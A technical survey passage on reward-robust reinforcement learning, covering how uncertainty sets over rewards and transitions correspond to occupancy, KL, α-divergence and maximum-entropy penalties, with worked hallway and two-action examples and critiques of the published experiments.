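Gadot and colleagues extended the link between robustness and regularisation beyond rectangular sets to coupled norm balls. If the errors over all state-action pairs together satisfy ‖Δr‖ₚ ≤ α, the same inequality applies to the whole occupancy measure, and the penalty is α‖μ‖_q. Later, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* still describes the link as a result about rectangular sets, and treats its own coupled set, defined by a correlation with the proxy reward, as outside it.

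They also give the worst reward in closed form:

r'(s, a) = r(s, a) − α ( μ(s, a)/‖μ‖_q )^(q−1)

For p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the adversary lowers each reward in proportion to the time the agent spends on that pair. An error does more damage at a pair the agent visits more often, but the adversary still spreads the errors out because the budget counts their squares, so one large error uses more of it than several small ones with the same total. The total damage is greatest when a little extra budget would do the same damage at every pair, which happens when the errors are proportional to μ. For p = 1, a large error uses no more budget per unit than a small one, so the adversary puts the whole budget on the most visited pair. As p approaches infinity, the adversary lowers every reward by α.

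The hallway robot earns 0.3 for waiting, 0 for going and 1.2 for kitchen work. Suppose the errors in these three rewards lie in a ball of radius 0.9, so that their squares add up to at most 0.81. The policy with the highest guaranteed return then leaves the hallway with probability 2/3 at each step. The robot spends 0.2 of its time waiting, 0.4 going and 0.4 working, so its nominal return is 0.54. The norm of these shares is √(0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16) = 0.6, so the penalty is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the guaranteed return is 0.

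No policy can guarantee a higher return than this. The worst errors are 0.9 × (0.2, 0.4, 0.4)/0.6, or 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. They change the three rewards to 0, −0.6 and 0.6. In this MDP the share of time spent going always equals the share spent working, so every policy returns 0 under these rewards. The best nominal policy, going at once, guarantees only −0.04.

The penalty depends on whether the radius of 0.9 applies to each pair, to each state or to the whole reward function:

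| Limit on the errors | Penalty | Always wait | Toss a coin | Go at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair separately | Σ μ(s, a) α(s, a) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each state separately | Σ μ(s) αₛ ‖πₛ‖₂ | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| All pairs together | α ‖μ‖₂ | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

With a separate limit for each state-action pair, the penalty is an average of the radii, weighted by the time the agent spends on each pair. If the radii are equal, the penalty is constant and doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. Unequal radii steer the agent away from the less certain rewards. With a separate limit for each state, the penalty averages the norms of the action probabilities. Tossing a coin lowers it in the hallway but not in the kitchen, where there is only one action. Going at once doesn't lower it in either place, because the robot's action is predictable in both. With a single limit on all the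 errors, the penalty also falls when the robot divides its time between states.

Gadot and colleagues compare the norm of the occupancy measure to an entropy because the norm is smallest when the agent spreads its time evenly. With 100 state-action pairs, the penalty ranges from α for an agent that stays on one pair to α/10 for one that visits all of them equally. The flow constraints may rule out an even spread, and a designer may not want one. If some rewards are more certain than others, a weighted norm can make errors in the more certain rewards use up more of the adversary's budget. The weights must all be positive, because the adversary could lower the reward of a pair with zero weight without limit.

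In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use volume to argue that rectangular sets are too conservative. As the number of dimensions grows, a ball fills an exponentially small fraction of the smallest rectangular set around it. With ten uncertain rewards, that set is a cube and the fraction is about 0.25%. But volume exaggerates the effect on the agent. The cube's penalty is α and the ball's is α‖μ‖₂, which is at least α/√10, so the penalties differ by a factor of at most 3.2 for any policy.

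### Training with the occupancy penalty

The occupancy penalty is harder to optimise than a separate penalty in each state. Changing the policy in one state changes how often the agent visits the others, and with that the penalty everywhere, so one cannot improve the policy state by state with a Bellman update. Gadot and colleagues use policy gradients instead. At each step, they

1. compute the occupancy measure of the current policy,
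2. use it to find the worst reward, and
3. take an ordinary policy-gradient step as if that reward were fixed.

The worst reward changes as the policy changes, but ignoring this does not bias the gradient step. At the worst reward, a small change in Δr has no first-order effect on the return, so the gradient of the guaranteed return equals the gradient under the current worst reward. Gadot and colleagues prove that the method comes within ε of the best guaranteed return after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, as in an ordinary MDP. For uncertain transitions, the bound they cite is proportional to 1/ε⁴. Their proof requires p to be greater than 1 and finite. At p = 1, a tiny change of policy can make the adversary jump from one pair to another, so the guaranteed return has kinks.

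The tail-risk test described earlier, where the coupled policy did better than the s-rectangular one in the worst 5% of cases, used MDPs with five actions and 5, 10 or 15 states, for which occupancies could be computed exactly. Only one random seed is listed, so the test shows that the advantage can occur but not how common it is.

They also tested the method on two simulated control tasks that are too large for exact calculation: Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must get out of a valley, and Ant, in which a four-legged robot must walk forward. They added a penalty to each reward, for accelerations below a threshold in Mountain Car and for sideways positions within a range in Ant. The size of this range was fixed in training and varied in the tests. They compared their method, the occupancy penalty, with PPO, on which it was built, and with domain randomisation, which varied the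 reward during training and so included the kind of change made in the tests. Over 10 random seeds, the occupancy penalty did better than both when the range was far from its training value.

It also beat PPO under the unchanged reward. A robust policy should normally give up some nominal return, so part of the benefit probably came from easier optimisation rather than protection against reward errors. Gadot and colleagues cite earlier evidence that regularisation can improve average performance. The guarantee would not have covered the largest changes, because widening the range in Ant from 1 to 4 can lower the reward by as much as 16 in a single step, while the radius in training was 0.05.

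The large-scale version also has a problem in how it estimates occupancies. The printed update moves the estimate for a state towards γ times the estimate for the next state, plus 1 if the episode began there. But a state's occupancy depends on the states that lead into it, not on those that follow. For a hallway robot that goes to the kitchen at once, the printed rule would converge to an occupancy of zero for the kitchen, where the robot spends half its time. If the code follows the same rule, the Mountain Car and Ant results come from a different penalty from the one in the theorem.

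### Uncertain transitions add a penalty on values

A similar calculation works for transition errors within a single Bellman update, where the values of the next states are held fixed. The expected next value is linear in the transition probabilities. If the true probabilities are P − ΔP, the agent loses the inner product of ΔP with a table that has the entry γ π(a|s) v(s') for each action and next state. The norm of this table is γ‖πₛ‖‖v‖. When the errors in each state lie in Euclidean balls of radius αʳ for rewards and αᴾ for transitions, the total penalty is

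‖πₛ‖ ( αʳ + γ αᴾ ‖v‖ )

Derman and colleagues call an MDP with this penalty twice regularised, because the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function v. Doubling every reward doubles v, so the same transition error lowers the return by twice as much. A penalty that depends only on the policy does not adjust for this, because its weight stays as the designer set it.

However, the term ‖v‖ is too pessimistic. Transition errors matter only if some next states are worth more than others, but ‖v‖ can be large even when all are worth the same. The ball also contains altered "probabilities" that do not add up to 1. In 2022, Kumar, Levy, Wang and Mannor excluded these alterations, which replaced ‖v‖ with the distance between v and the nearest constant function. Under the nominal reward, the best values are 1.2 for the hallway and 2.4 for the kitchen. Their norm is 2.68, but their distance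 from the nearest constant, 1.8, is 0.85. Adding 10 to every reward would raise the norm to 30.8 and leave the distance unchanged.

The transition radius αᴾ also has to be small. To guarantee that repeated updates converge, Derman and colleagues require it to be less than (1 − γ)/(γ√S), where S is the number of states. With 100 states and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.001. Their proof that the resulting policy is optimal uses a second bound, which they find hard to interpret. It equals the smallest transition probability out of the state, so it is zero whenever some next state is impossible, as is the case in most grids.

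When transition errors share one budget across all states, there is no equally simple formula. Kumar and colleagues show that for a p-norm ball the return of a fixed policy falls by

γ max over b, k of ⟨k, v⟩⟨μ, b⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k, v_b⟩)

Here b divides the budget among state-action pairs, and k is the direction in which the adversary shifts the next-state probabilities. The numerator is large if the shift moves the agent towards low-value states and the budget is concentrated on pairs the agent visits often. The denominator corrects for the shift's effect on how often the agent visits each pair. In it, v_b is the agent's value function with b as the reward. Unlike α‖μ‖_q, this penalty still contains a search over the adversary's choices, though they argue that the general NP-hardness result does not apply to it.

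### How much computation the penalty saves

Derman and colleagues measured the time saved on a 5 × 5 grid with uncertain rewards and transitions. Evaluating one policy took 0.008 seconds without robustness, 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a numerical solver that searched for the worst case at every update. The penalty and the solver gave the same values, as the theorem predicts. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and 98 to 119 seconds with the solver.

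A general-purpose solver is a weak baseline for a problem with a known formula. The specialised algorithms of Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann need on the order of SA log(SA) operations per update for S states and A actions, compared with SA for the penalty, so the penalty saves only a logarithmic factor. Its more lasting advantages are that it works for any norm and is easy to add to existing learning algorithms.

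In Q-learning, for example, the agent subtracts αʳ + γαᴾ‖v‖ from each reward it observes. Derman and colleagues prove that this method converges to the robust values when the set is (s,a)-rectangular. On a 10 × 10 grid where a rover had to avoid rocks, the method learned within 4 seconds, while robust Q-learning with a solver took more than two minutes. When they made the rover's moves more random after training, both robust methods held up better than ordinary Q-learning. A version with neural networks has to estimate ‖v‖ from a sample of past states. On three standard control tasks, this version took about 0.8 milliseconds per learning step, compared with 7.5 for the solver-based version and 0.25 for the non-robust algorithm. It was usually as robust as the solver-based version to changes in quantities such as gravity, and on one task it was more robust.

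These experiments provide little evidence about robustness to wrong rewards, because the tests changed only the transitions. The reward radius was also the same for every state-action pair. In a task that never ends, a uniform radius subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so it cannot affect behaviour. In a task with episodes, it acts as a small penalty on each step. Any robustness the agents gained must therefore have come almost entirely from the penalty on values.

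### Games with several players

*Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) extends the equivalence to Markov games, in which several agents act in the same environment, each with its own reward. (This is Jeremy McMahan, who was not involved in the Double Oracle algorithm.) A robust Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can improve its own worst case by deviating alone. The paper proves that, for s-rectangular sets, the robust equilibria are exactly the ordinary equilibria of a game in which the support function of each player's uncertainty set is subtracted from that player's reward. Each player's penalty also depends on the other players' policies, which help determine which outcomes occur.

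An (s,a)-rectangular set of rewards is the easy case for a single agent, but with two players it can make an easily solved game hard to solve. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently. Suppose an outcome is nominally worth 0 to both players, but the reward may be wrong by 1. Each player prepares for its own worst case, so both plan as if the outcome were worth −1 to them, and their payoffs no longer add up to zero. By choosing the possible errors separately for each outcome, McMahan and colleagues can turn a zero-sum game into any two-player game. Finding a robust equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard even with a single state, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game, a problem for which researchers believe no efficient algorithm exists.

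The difficulty disappears if each player's penalty is the sum of two terms, one depending only on its own policy and the other only on its opponent's. Neither player can influence the second term, so both can ignore it, which leaves a zero-sum game with a separate penalty for each player. If these penalties are strongly convex and easy to compute, an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. Entropy penalties have this form, as do norm penalties on each player's own action probabilities.

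## From a penalty on the policy to the adversary it implies

The conversion from sets to penalties also works in reverse. Given an existing entropy or KL penalty, one can work out which reward errors it guards against.

Rewriting a convex penalty Ω(μ), weight included, through its conjugate Ω* turns the agent's objective ⟨μ, r⟩ − Ω(μ) into

min over Δr of [ ⟨μ, r − Δr⟩ + Ω*(Δr) ]

The adversary in this game may choose any reward error Δr, but its choice adds Ω*(Δr) to the agent's objective. In a reward-robust MDP, the adversary may choose only errors inside the uncertainty set, and no such term is added.

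### A single decision

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, worked out this game for one decision and a KL penalty. They were interested in agents that cannot evaluate every option and so move only a limited distance from a prior policy π₀. In the equivalent game, the agent chooses action probabilities π(a). An imaginary adversary then subtracts a cost C(a) from each reward and pays Σ π₀(a) exp(βC(a)) for doing so. Its best costs are

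C(a) = (1/β) log [ π(a) / (βπ₀(a)) ]

The adversary lowers the reward most for actions that the agent takes much more often than the prior policy does. Ortega and Lee also prove that if the agent plays its best policy, these reductions leave every action with the same net reward. This is a property of a Nash equilibrium, where a player who randomises must be indifferent between the actions it randomises over.

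Brekelmans and colleagues later divided the penalty on Ortega and Lee's adversary by β, which removes the β inside the logarithm. This changes the amount subtracted from each reward by the same constant, so the agent's policy stays the same. But with nominal rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and a uniform prior, the original adversary would raise both rewards to 1.27 at β = 10, and lower both by about 23 at β = 0.1. Only the later version gives changes that make sense as errors around the nominal reward.

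### Decisions over time

Ortega and Lee argue that one decision is enough in principle, because an agent can choose a whole policy at the start. However, this hides the individual states, so one cannot see where the adversary changes the reward. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, worked with occupancy measures instead. They prove that for any concave objective on the occupancy measure, under a mild continuity condition, the best achievable value equals

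min over r' of [ best return under r' + price of r' ]

When the policy's penalty is Ω, the adversary's penalty for replacing r with r' is Ω*(r − r'). The theorem also covers objectives without a nominal reward, such as imitating an expert or visiting all states evenly.

Husain and colleagues then find the form of the worst reward. Provided that a larger error never costs the adversary less, it is

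r'(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s, a) V(s')

for some function V of the state. Every policy has the same return under such a reward. The expected discounted rewards along a run are those of V(s₀) − γV(s₁), then γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂), and so on, so everything cancels except V(s₀).

They stress that the regularised policy is optimal for the worst reward, but so is every other policy, as in the earlier hallway examples. To see what the regularised policy protects against, we need to know which other rewards the adversary could have chosen.

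### The reward set behind a KL penalty

Brekelmans and colleagues supplied this missing part for KL penalties and a wider family of divergences. The KL case takes only a few lines. In a single state, using the conjugate with the correction terms described earlier, the penalty is

(1/β) KL(π‖π₀) = max over Δr of Σ π(a)Δr(a) − (1/β) [ Σ π₀(a) exp(βΔr(a)) − 1 ]

Setting the derivative with respect to Δr(a) to zero gives π(a) = π₀(a) exp(βΔr(a)), so the worst error is

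Δr(a) = (1/β) log [ π(a)/π₀(a) ]

At this error, the sum inside the brackets equals Σ π(a) = 1. The term penalising the adversary is therefore zero, leaving exactly the KL penalty on the policy.

To turn the price into a set, note that no error can exceed the maximum, so every Δr satisfies

Σ π(a)Δr(a) ≤ (1/β) KL(π‖π₀) + (1/β) [ Σ π₀(a) exp(βΔr(a)) − 1 ]

Suppose now that the adversary pays nothing but may only use errors for which

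Σ π₀(a) exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1

The bracket is then zero or negative, so no such error lowers the agent's expected reward by more than the KL penalty, and the worst error lowers it by exactly that much. The penalty is therefore the support function of this set of errors.

In an MDP the constraint applies in each state separately, so the set is s-rectangular. Weighting each state by the time the agent spends there gives a guarantee for every reward r' in the set:

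⟨μ, r'⟩ ≥ ⟨μ, r⟩ − (1/β) Σₛ μ(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π₀(·|s))

The agent's policy π does not appear in the constraint, so an agent with a KL penalty solves a reward-robust MDP whose set of rewards is fixed in advance. For the same penalty, Derman and colleagues have a separate set for each policy, which contains the rewards that are nowhere lower than the worst reward for that policy. The fixed set is the union of these sets.

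In the two-action example with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp r(a). The first action has probability 3.004/(3.004 + 2.226) = 0.574. The worst errors are log(0.5744/0.5) = 0.139 and log(0.4256/0.5) = −0.161. The adversary thus lowers the first reward from 1.1 to 0.961 and raises the second from 0.8 to 0.961. These errors use up the whole constraint:

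0.5 × exp(0.139) + 0.5 × exp(−0.161) = 0.574 + 0.426 = 1

The agent's average nominal reward is 0.972 and its KL penalty is 0.011, which also leaves 0.961.

The adversary raises the second reward because it can lower one reward in a state only by raising another in the same state. More generally, Jensen's inequality implies that every error in the set satisfies Σ π₀(a)Δr(a) ≤ 0, so the reference policy does at least as well under every reward in the set as under the nominal one. If the reference policy would do worse under the true reward than under the nominal one, the true reward lies outside the set, however heavy the penalty.

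*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) includes a separate budget ε in its version of the set, which lets the adversary lower every reward by a further ε. This reduces the guaranteed return of every policy by exactly ε, so the best policy stays the same and one can enlarge the set in this way without retraining the agent.

### Advantages and indifference

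The worst errors against the best policy have a simple meaning. If Q(s, a) again stands for an action's nominal reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the value of a state under a KL penalty is

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(βQ(s, a))

and the best policy is π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]). Substituting this policy into the formula for the worst error gives

Δr(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

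The right-hand side is the action's advantage, or how much its value exceeds the state's overall value. The adversary subtracts this advantage from the reward, which lowers the reward when the advantage is positive and raises it when the advantage is negative. As a result, Q(s, a) − Δr(s, a) equals V(s) for every action, which extends Ortega and Lee's indifference result to decisions over time. The perturbed rewards may still differ between actions, because the actions can lead to states with different values. Moving the future value to the other side gives r − Δr = V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s, a) V(s'), the form Husain and colleagues found.

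The agent is indifferent between actions only under the best policy. In the two-action example, an agent that tosses a fair coin matches the reference policy, so its worst error is zero for both actions. The rewards stay at 1.1 and 0.8, and the agent could do better by taking the first action more often. Brekelmans and colleagues use this to check training. If Q − Δr differs between the actions in a state, the agent has not yet found the regularised optimum.

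Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give another interpretation of the worst reward, using potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant, so it preserves their ranking. The worst reward is a zero reward shaped with Φ = −V, so the adversary has removed everything in the nominal reward that favoured one policy over another.

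Liu and colleagues point out that sets of possible rewards usually contain many groups of rewards that differ only by shaping. An algorithm that searches for the worst reward using noisy estimates can waste steps moving between rewards in the same group. Their method keeps one reward from each group. In their experiments, it earned higher returns than other robust methods, and its returns fell less when the rewards changed.

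The choice of representative matters because a worst-case objective depends on the level of the returns as well as their ranking. Suppose each of two actions can have any reward between 0 and 1. Every policy then guarantees a return of 0. Subtracting the second action's reward from both leaves the ranking of policies unchanged for each pair of rewards, but a policy that takes the first action with probability p now guarantees only −p. Liu and colleagues avoid this by setting Φ to zero in the starting state, so that later rewards cancel any shift in an early one.

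### The weight of the penalty and the reference policy

The table shows how β changes the two-action example when the reference policy is uniform. The last column gives the limit on how far any error in the set can lower the first reward. The adversary can approach this limit only by raising the second reward without bound.

| β | Probability of first action | Worst error, first action | Worst error, second action | Both perturbed rewards | Limit on a fall in the first reward |
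|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.507 | 0.149 | −0.151 | 0.951 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.139 | −0.161 | 0.961 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.064 | −0.236 | 1.036 | 0.07 |

A heavier penalty (a smaller β) gives a much larger set, but the worst errors hardly grow once β is below 1, because the agent also moves closer to the reference policy and leaves the adversary less to exploit. For a fixed policy, the worst errors are proportional to 1/β, so an agent that took the first action with probability 0.574 at β = 0.1 would face errors of 1.39 and −1.61.

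As β approaches zero, the constraint approaches Σ π₀(a)Δr(a) ≤ 0, so the adversary can lower one reward if it raises another proportionally. As β grows, the same reduction requires a larger rise. To lower the first reward by 0.05, the adversary must raise the second by 0.053 at β = 1 and by 0.105 at β = 10. As β approaches infinity, the adversary loses the ability to lower any reward.

The reference policy determines which rewards the adversary can lower most. The limit for an action is (1/β) log(1/π₀(a)), which is the KL penalty for always taking that action. If the reference policy takes the first action two thirds of the time and β = 1, the limit is 0.41 for the first reward and 1.10 for the second. The agent now takes the first action with probability 0.73, and the worst errors are 0.09 and −0.21. The set thus offers the least protection for actions that the reference policy already takes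 nearly all the time. At the other extreme, if the reference policy never takes an action, the adversary can lower its reward without limit and the agent must avoid it altogether. (An entropy bonus with no reference policy leads to the same behaviour as a uniform reference, but to a different set.)

### Other divergences

Brekelmans and colleagues extend the analysis to α-divergences, which for two policies are

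D_α = [ 1 − Σ π₀(a)^(1−α) π(a)^α ] / [ α(1 − α) ]

This α is unrelated to the radius of a norm ball. The formula becomes KL(π‖π₀) as α approaches 1 and the reverse divergence, KL(π₀‖π), as α approaches 0. The worst error again depends on the ratio π/π₀, but it has a power in place of the logarithm and an extra term that is the same for every action in a state.

Under each of these penalties, the adversary can lower the reward for a single action by at most the penalty for always taking that action. With two actions and a uniform reference policy, this limit is 0.69/β for KL and 0.5/β for α = 2. For α = 0 or below there is no limit, because the penalty is infinite if the agent drops an action that the reference policy uses. The differences between these penalties mostly matter when the penalty is light. Under a heavy penalty the agent stays close to π₀, where all α-divergences are nearly equal,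 and the sets in Brekelmans and colleagues' plots look much alike.

Setting α = 2 can also make the agent drop an action completely. In the two-action example with a uniform reference policy, this happens once β exceeds about 6.7. At β = 10 the agent always takes the first action, whereas with a KL penalty it would still take the second about 5% of the time. The worst errors are 0.05 and −0.15, which change the rewards to 1.05 and 0.95, so the agent strictly prefers the first action and indifference fails. The adversary gains nothing by raising the second reward further, because the agent never takes the second action. Indifference therefore holds only among the actions that the agent uses.

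### Penalising time spent instead of action probabilities

A designer can also penalise the divergence of the whole occupancy measure μ from a reference μ₀. For KL, the formulas keep their form. The worst error is (1/β) log[μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a)], and the constraint becomes

Σ μ₀(s, a) exp(βΔr(s, a)) ≤ 1

with the sum over all state-action pairs. The errors in different states now share one constraint, so the set is coupled. The adversary can lower a reward in one state and make up for it in another.

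For the hallway robot, let β = 1 and let the reference policy choose between the two actions with equal probability. The table shows the nominal rewards in the first row and the rewards after the worst errors below it.

| Penalty | Probability of leaving the hallway | Waiting | Going | Kitchen work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.20 |
| KL on action probabilities | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.18 | 1.20 |
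| KL on occupancy | 0.57 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 1.11 |

With either penalty, every policy returns 0.51 under the worst reward. But when the penalty is on action probabilities, the adversary cannot lower the reward for kitchen work. The kitchen has only one action, so the constraint there is exp(βΔr) ≤ 1, which rules out any fall for any β. A penalty on occupancy lets the adversary lower this reward if it raises another. Neither penalty allows the earlier mistake, in which kitchen work was really worth only 0.3, because that mistake lowers the return of the coin-tossing reference policy.

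Ashlag and colleagues compare penalties on action probabilities with penalties on the state distribution, which is the share of time the agent spends in each state. They describe the first as protection against an adversary that sees only how the agent acts in each state, and the second as protection against one that also knows where the agent spends its time. Under a penalty on the state distribution alone, the adversary lowers the average reward in the states the agent visits most. The agent can reduce the damage by dividing its time between several good routes, but randomising its actions along a single route may help little. Ashlag and colleagues also prove that the set of rewards the adversary can choose from grows with the weight of the penalty. At one extreme, the adversary can lower the average reward in each state by at most ε. At the other, only the mean of these changes over all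 states is limited to ε, so a large fall in one state can be offset elsewhere.

Brekelmans and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in how their method turns the penalty's convex conjugate into a set of reward errors when the penalty is an α-divergence on the occupancy. The conjugate is no longer zero at the worst error, and if α is below 1 it is negative. In that case, a set that allows only errors with this conjugate value or less excludes the nominal reward, where the conjugate is zero. The problem comes from how they extend the divergence to vectors that do not add up to 1. To avoid it, the set can be defined directly as the errors that lower no occupancy measure's return by more than that measure's penalty. This set always contains the nominal reward, and its support function is still the penalty.

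### A grid world and two tests with altered rewards

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the theory in a small grid where the agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. They trained agents by Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and three different penalty weights, then calculated the worst error for every move as (1/β) log(π/π₀). In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. The errors are large and the agent often moves at random when the penalty is heavy, while a light penalty gives small errors and an agent that nearly always takes the best route. In every square, Q − Δr is the same for all four moves, which confirms that training had reached the regularised optimum.

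The experiment shows what the implied adversary looks like, but it does not test how the agents perform under unseen rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues calculated the errors after training. They did not run the agents in a grid with altered rewards to compare their returns with those of an unregularised agent.

Husain and colleagues ran such a test on two simulated control tasks, altering the rewards during training and then measuring performance under the true reward. In Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or less, which made bad positions look better than they were. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot has to run forward, they added about 3 to every reward of 0 or less. In both tasks, agents with a moderate entropy penalty did better than agents with none, while the heaviest penalties made performance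 worse.

The theorem does not explain this benefit. The reward in Pendulum depends almost entirely on the pendulum's angle and speed, so the alteration raised the rewards for nearly all actions in a bad position together. The true reward is therefore lower than the training reward for all of those actions, and the set of reward changes that a KL penalty protects against excludes errors of this kind. Husain and colleagues also report no comparison with agents trained on the true reward, so the penalty may have helped simply by improving exploration or optimisation.

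## What maximum-entropy learning protects against

Soft actor-critic and similar algorithms have no reference policy. They reward entropy directly, so the agent maximises

⟨μ, r⟩ + (1/β) Σₛ μ(s) H(π(·|s))

Engineers had long noticed that policies trained with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning cope well with disturbances, and Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine set out to prove which disturbances these are. Their theorems cover fewer cases than their experiments might suggest, and other researchers have disputed what the theorems imply when the reward is wrong.

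### Entropy as a prediction game

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, began with a known fact about prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives each action a probability q(a) and pays −log q(a) when the agent takes action a. The average payment is smallest when q equals the agent's policy π, and it then equals the entropy of π. Adding the nominal reward to both sides gives, for β = 1,

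Σ π(a) r(a) + H(π) = min over q of Σ π(a) [ r(a) − log q(a) ]

The right-hand side is a reward-robust problem in which the adversary may choose any policy q, and the reward of each action becomes r(a) − log q(a).

In one example, two actions have nominal rewards of 2 and 1. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary sets q to 1 for that action and the agent gets 2. If the agent takes the first action with probability 0.73, the worst q makes both actions worth 2.31, which is the highest reward the agent can guarantee.

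An experiment tested the result on ten random problems with five actions each. The maximum-entropy agent converged to the best worst-case reward. Fictitious play, in which each side keeps responding to the other's average past behaviour, did about as well when the agent could see the rewards of all five actions, but failed when it saw only the reward of the action it took.

The same paper also considers a goal that is fixed but hidden. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2, and the agent looks left with probability p on every try. The expected number of tries is 0.8/p + 0.2/(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 2/3, where it equals 1.8. In general, the best probability of trying each option is proportional to the square root of the agent's belief that the goal is there, and a maximum-entropy agent learns these probabilities if its reward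 for each option is half the logarithm of that belief. But this policy is best only for an agent without memory. An agent that remembers where it has looked can try left first and then right, which takes 1.2 tries on average.

### Theorems for rewards and transitions

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, described the set of rewards by a constraint. For episodes of T steps and β = 1, the adversary may choose any reward r' for which

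E[ Σₜ log Σₐ exp( r(sₜ, a) − r'(sₜ, a) ) ] ≤ ε

The expectation is over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes in some states if it makes small ones elsewhere. The theorem is that if rewards are finite and the policy gives every action some probability, then for some positive ε the worst return over this set equals the maximum-entropy objective.

The equality holds only when ε = 0. The budget term in the work of Ashlag and colleagues implies that a positive ε lowers the worst return by exactly ε. This matters when checking whether the set includes a particular error. In one example, an agent loses (a − a*)² for deviating from a preferred action a*, and the adversary halves this penalty and moves the preferred action by Δa. The constraint then requires a budget of about Δa² + 0.92 per step. (The printed formula adds a further log 20, which counts the range of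 actions twice.) Including a shift of 1 therefore lowers the guarantee by 1.92 per step.

The second theorem concerns transitions. It assumes that rewards are positive and that the entropy of the next state is finite, and it trains the agent on a different, pessimistic reward:

r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s'|s, a)

If J(π; P, r) is the expected total reward plus the policy's entropy under transitions P, the theorem states that

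min over P' of J(π; P', r) ≥ T exp( J(π; P, r̄) )

The adversary may choose any transitions P' that keep the expected value of Σₜ log Σ_{a,s'} P(s'|sₜ, a)/P'(s'|sₜ, a) at or below ε. The outer sum covers the steps of an episode, and the inner sum covers all actions and next states. The inner sum becomes large when P' makes a likely transition very unlikely.

The proof treats the change in transitions from P to P' as a change in reward. It first writes the expected return under P' as an average over episodes from P, weighting each episode by the ratio of its probability under P' to its probability under P. It then takes logarithms and applies Jensen's inequality, so that log P' − log P appears where a reward error would. The prediction argument then converts the worst such error into the entropy of actions and next states.

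As printed, however, the bound does not account for the adversary's budget. Suppose an episode has one step and two actions that each earn 1, the transitions are deterministic, and the agent chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin. The left-hand side is 1 + log 2 = 1.69 whatever the adversary does, but the right-hand side is 2. Subtracting ε inside the exponential repairs the bound, so the guarantee weakens as the set of transitions grows. Ashlag and colleagues include the ε term in a later theorem of the same kind.

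The pessimistic reward also makes the theorem hard to apply. In an episode of 100 steps, it divides each log reward by 100 but leaves the entropy bonus at full weight, so the optimal policy is usually far more random than one engineers would train. The designer must also know how random the transitions are in each state, unless they are equally random everywhere.

### Tests on simulated robots

Most of Eysenbach and Levine's experiments changed the environment rather than the reward. In one, they trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got around it, while an agent trained with almost no entropy bonus nearly always hit it. In another, they moved the puck to one side after 20 steps. Only the agent with the heaviest entropy bonus coped with the larger displacements.

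They also had a robot insert a peg into a hole, and searched for the hole position that made this hardest. Both kinds of agent succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only slightly. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded, and at larger distances neither did.

In a navigation task, maximum-entropy learning did more than add noise. The agent moved predictably near costly regions and more randomly once it had passed them, so it could often get around a new obstacle. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere to an ordinary policy also got the agent around the obstacle, but sent it into the costly regions.

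Eysenbach and Levine compared maximum-entropy learning with two 2019 methods that use an explicit adversary. In PR-MDP, the adversary sometimes takes over the agent's action, and in NR-MDP, it adds a disturbance to every action. They tested the methods by changing the masses of simulated walking and running robots. Maximum-entropy learning with a large entropy bonus was at least competitive, but PR-MDP with larger networks did best on Hopper, a one-legged robot, when the mass was large. The comparison is not entirely even, because the adversarial methods used an older learning algorithm. Giving them larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration brought no significant improvement apart from the Hopper result.

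These results are good evidence that varied behaviour helps when something blocks the usual route, but weaker evidence for the transition theorem. In the pushing task, the standard reward is negative, so its logarithm is undefined, and the entropy weight was only 0.01.

In the one robot experiment on rewards, Eysenbach and Levine evaluated each policy on four control tasks under its own worst reward, r − log π, and only maximum-entropy learning did well. But the average of r − log π over the policy's actions is the nominal reward plus the entropy, which a maximum-entropy agent already maximises. The experiment therefore confirms that the algorithm works, but does not test it on an independently chosen reward error.

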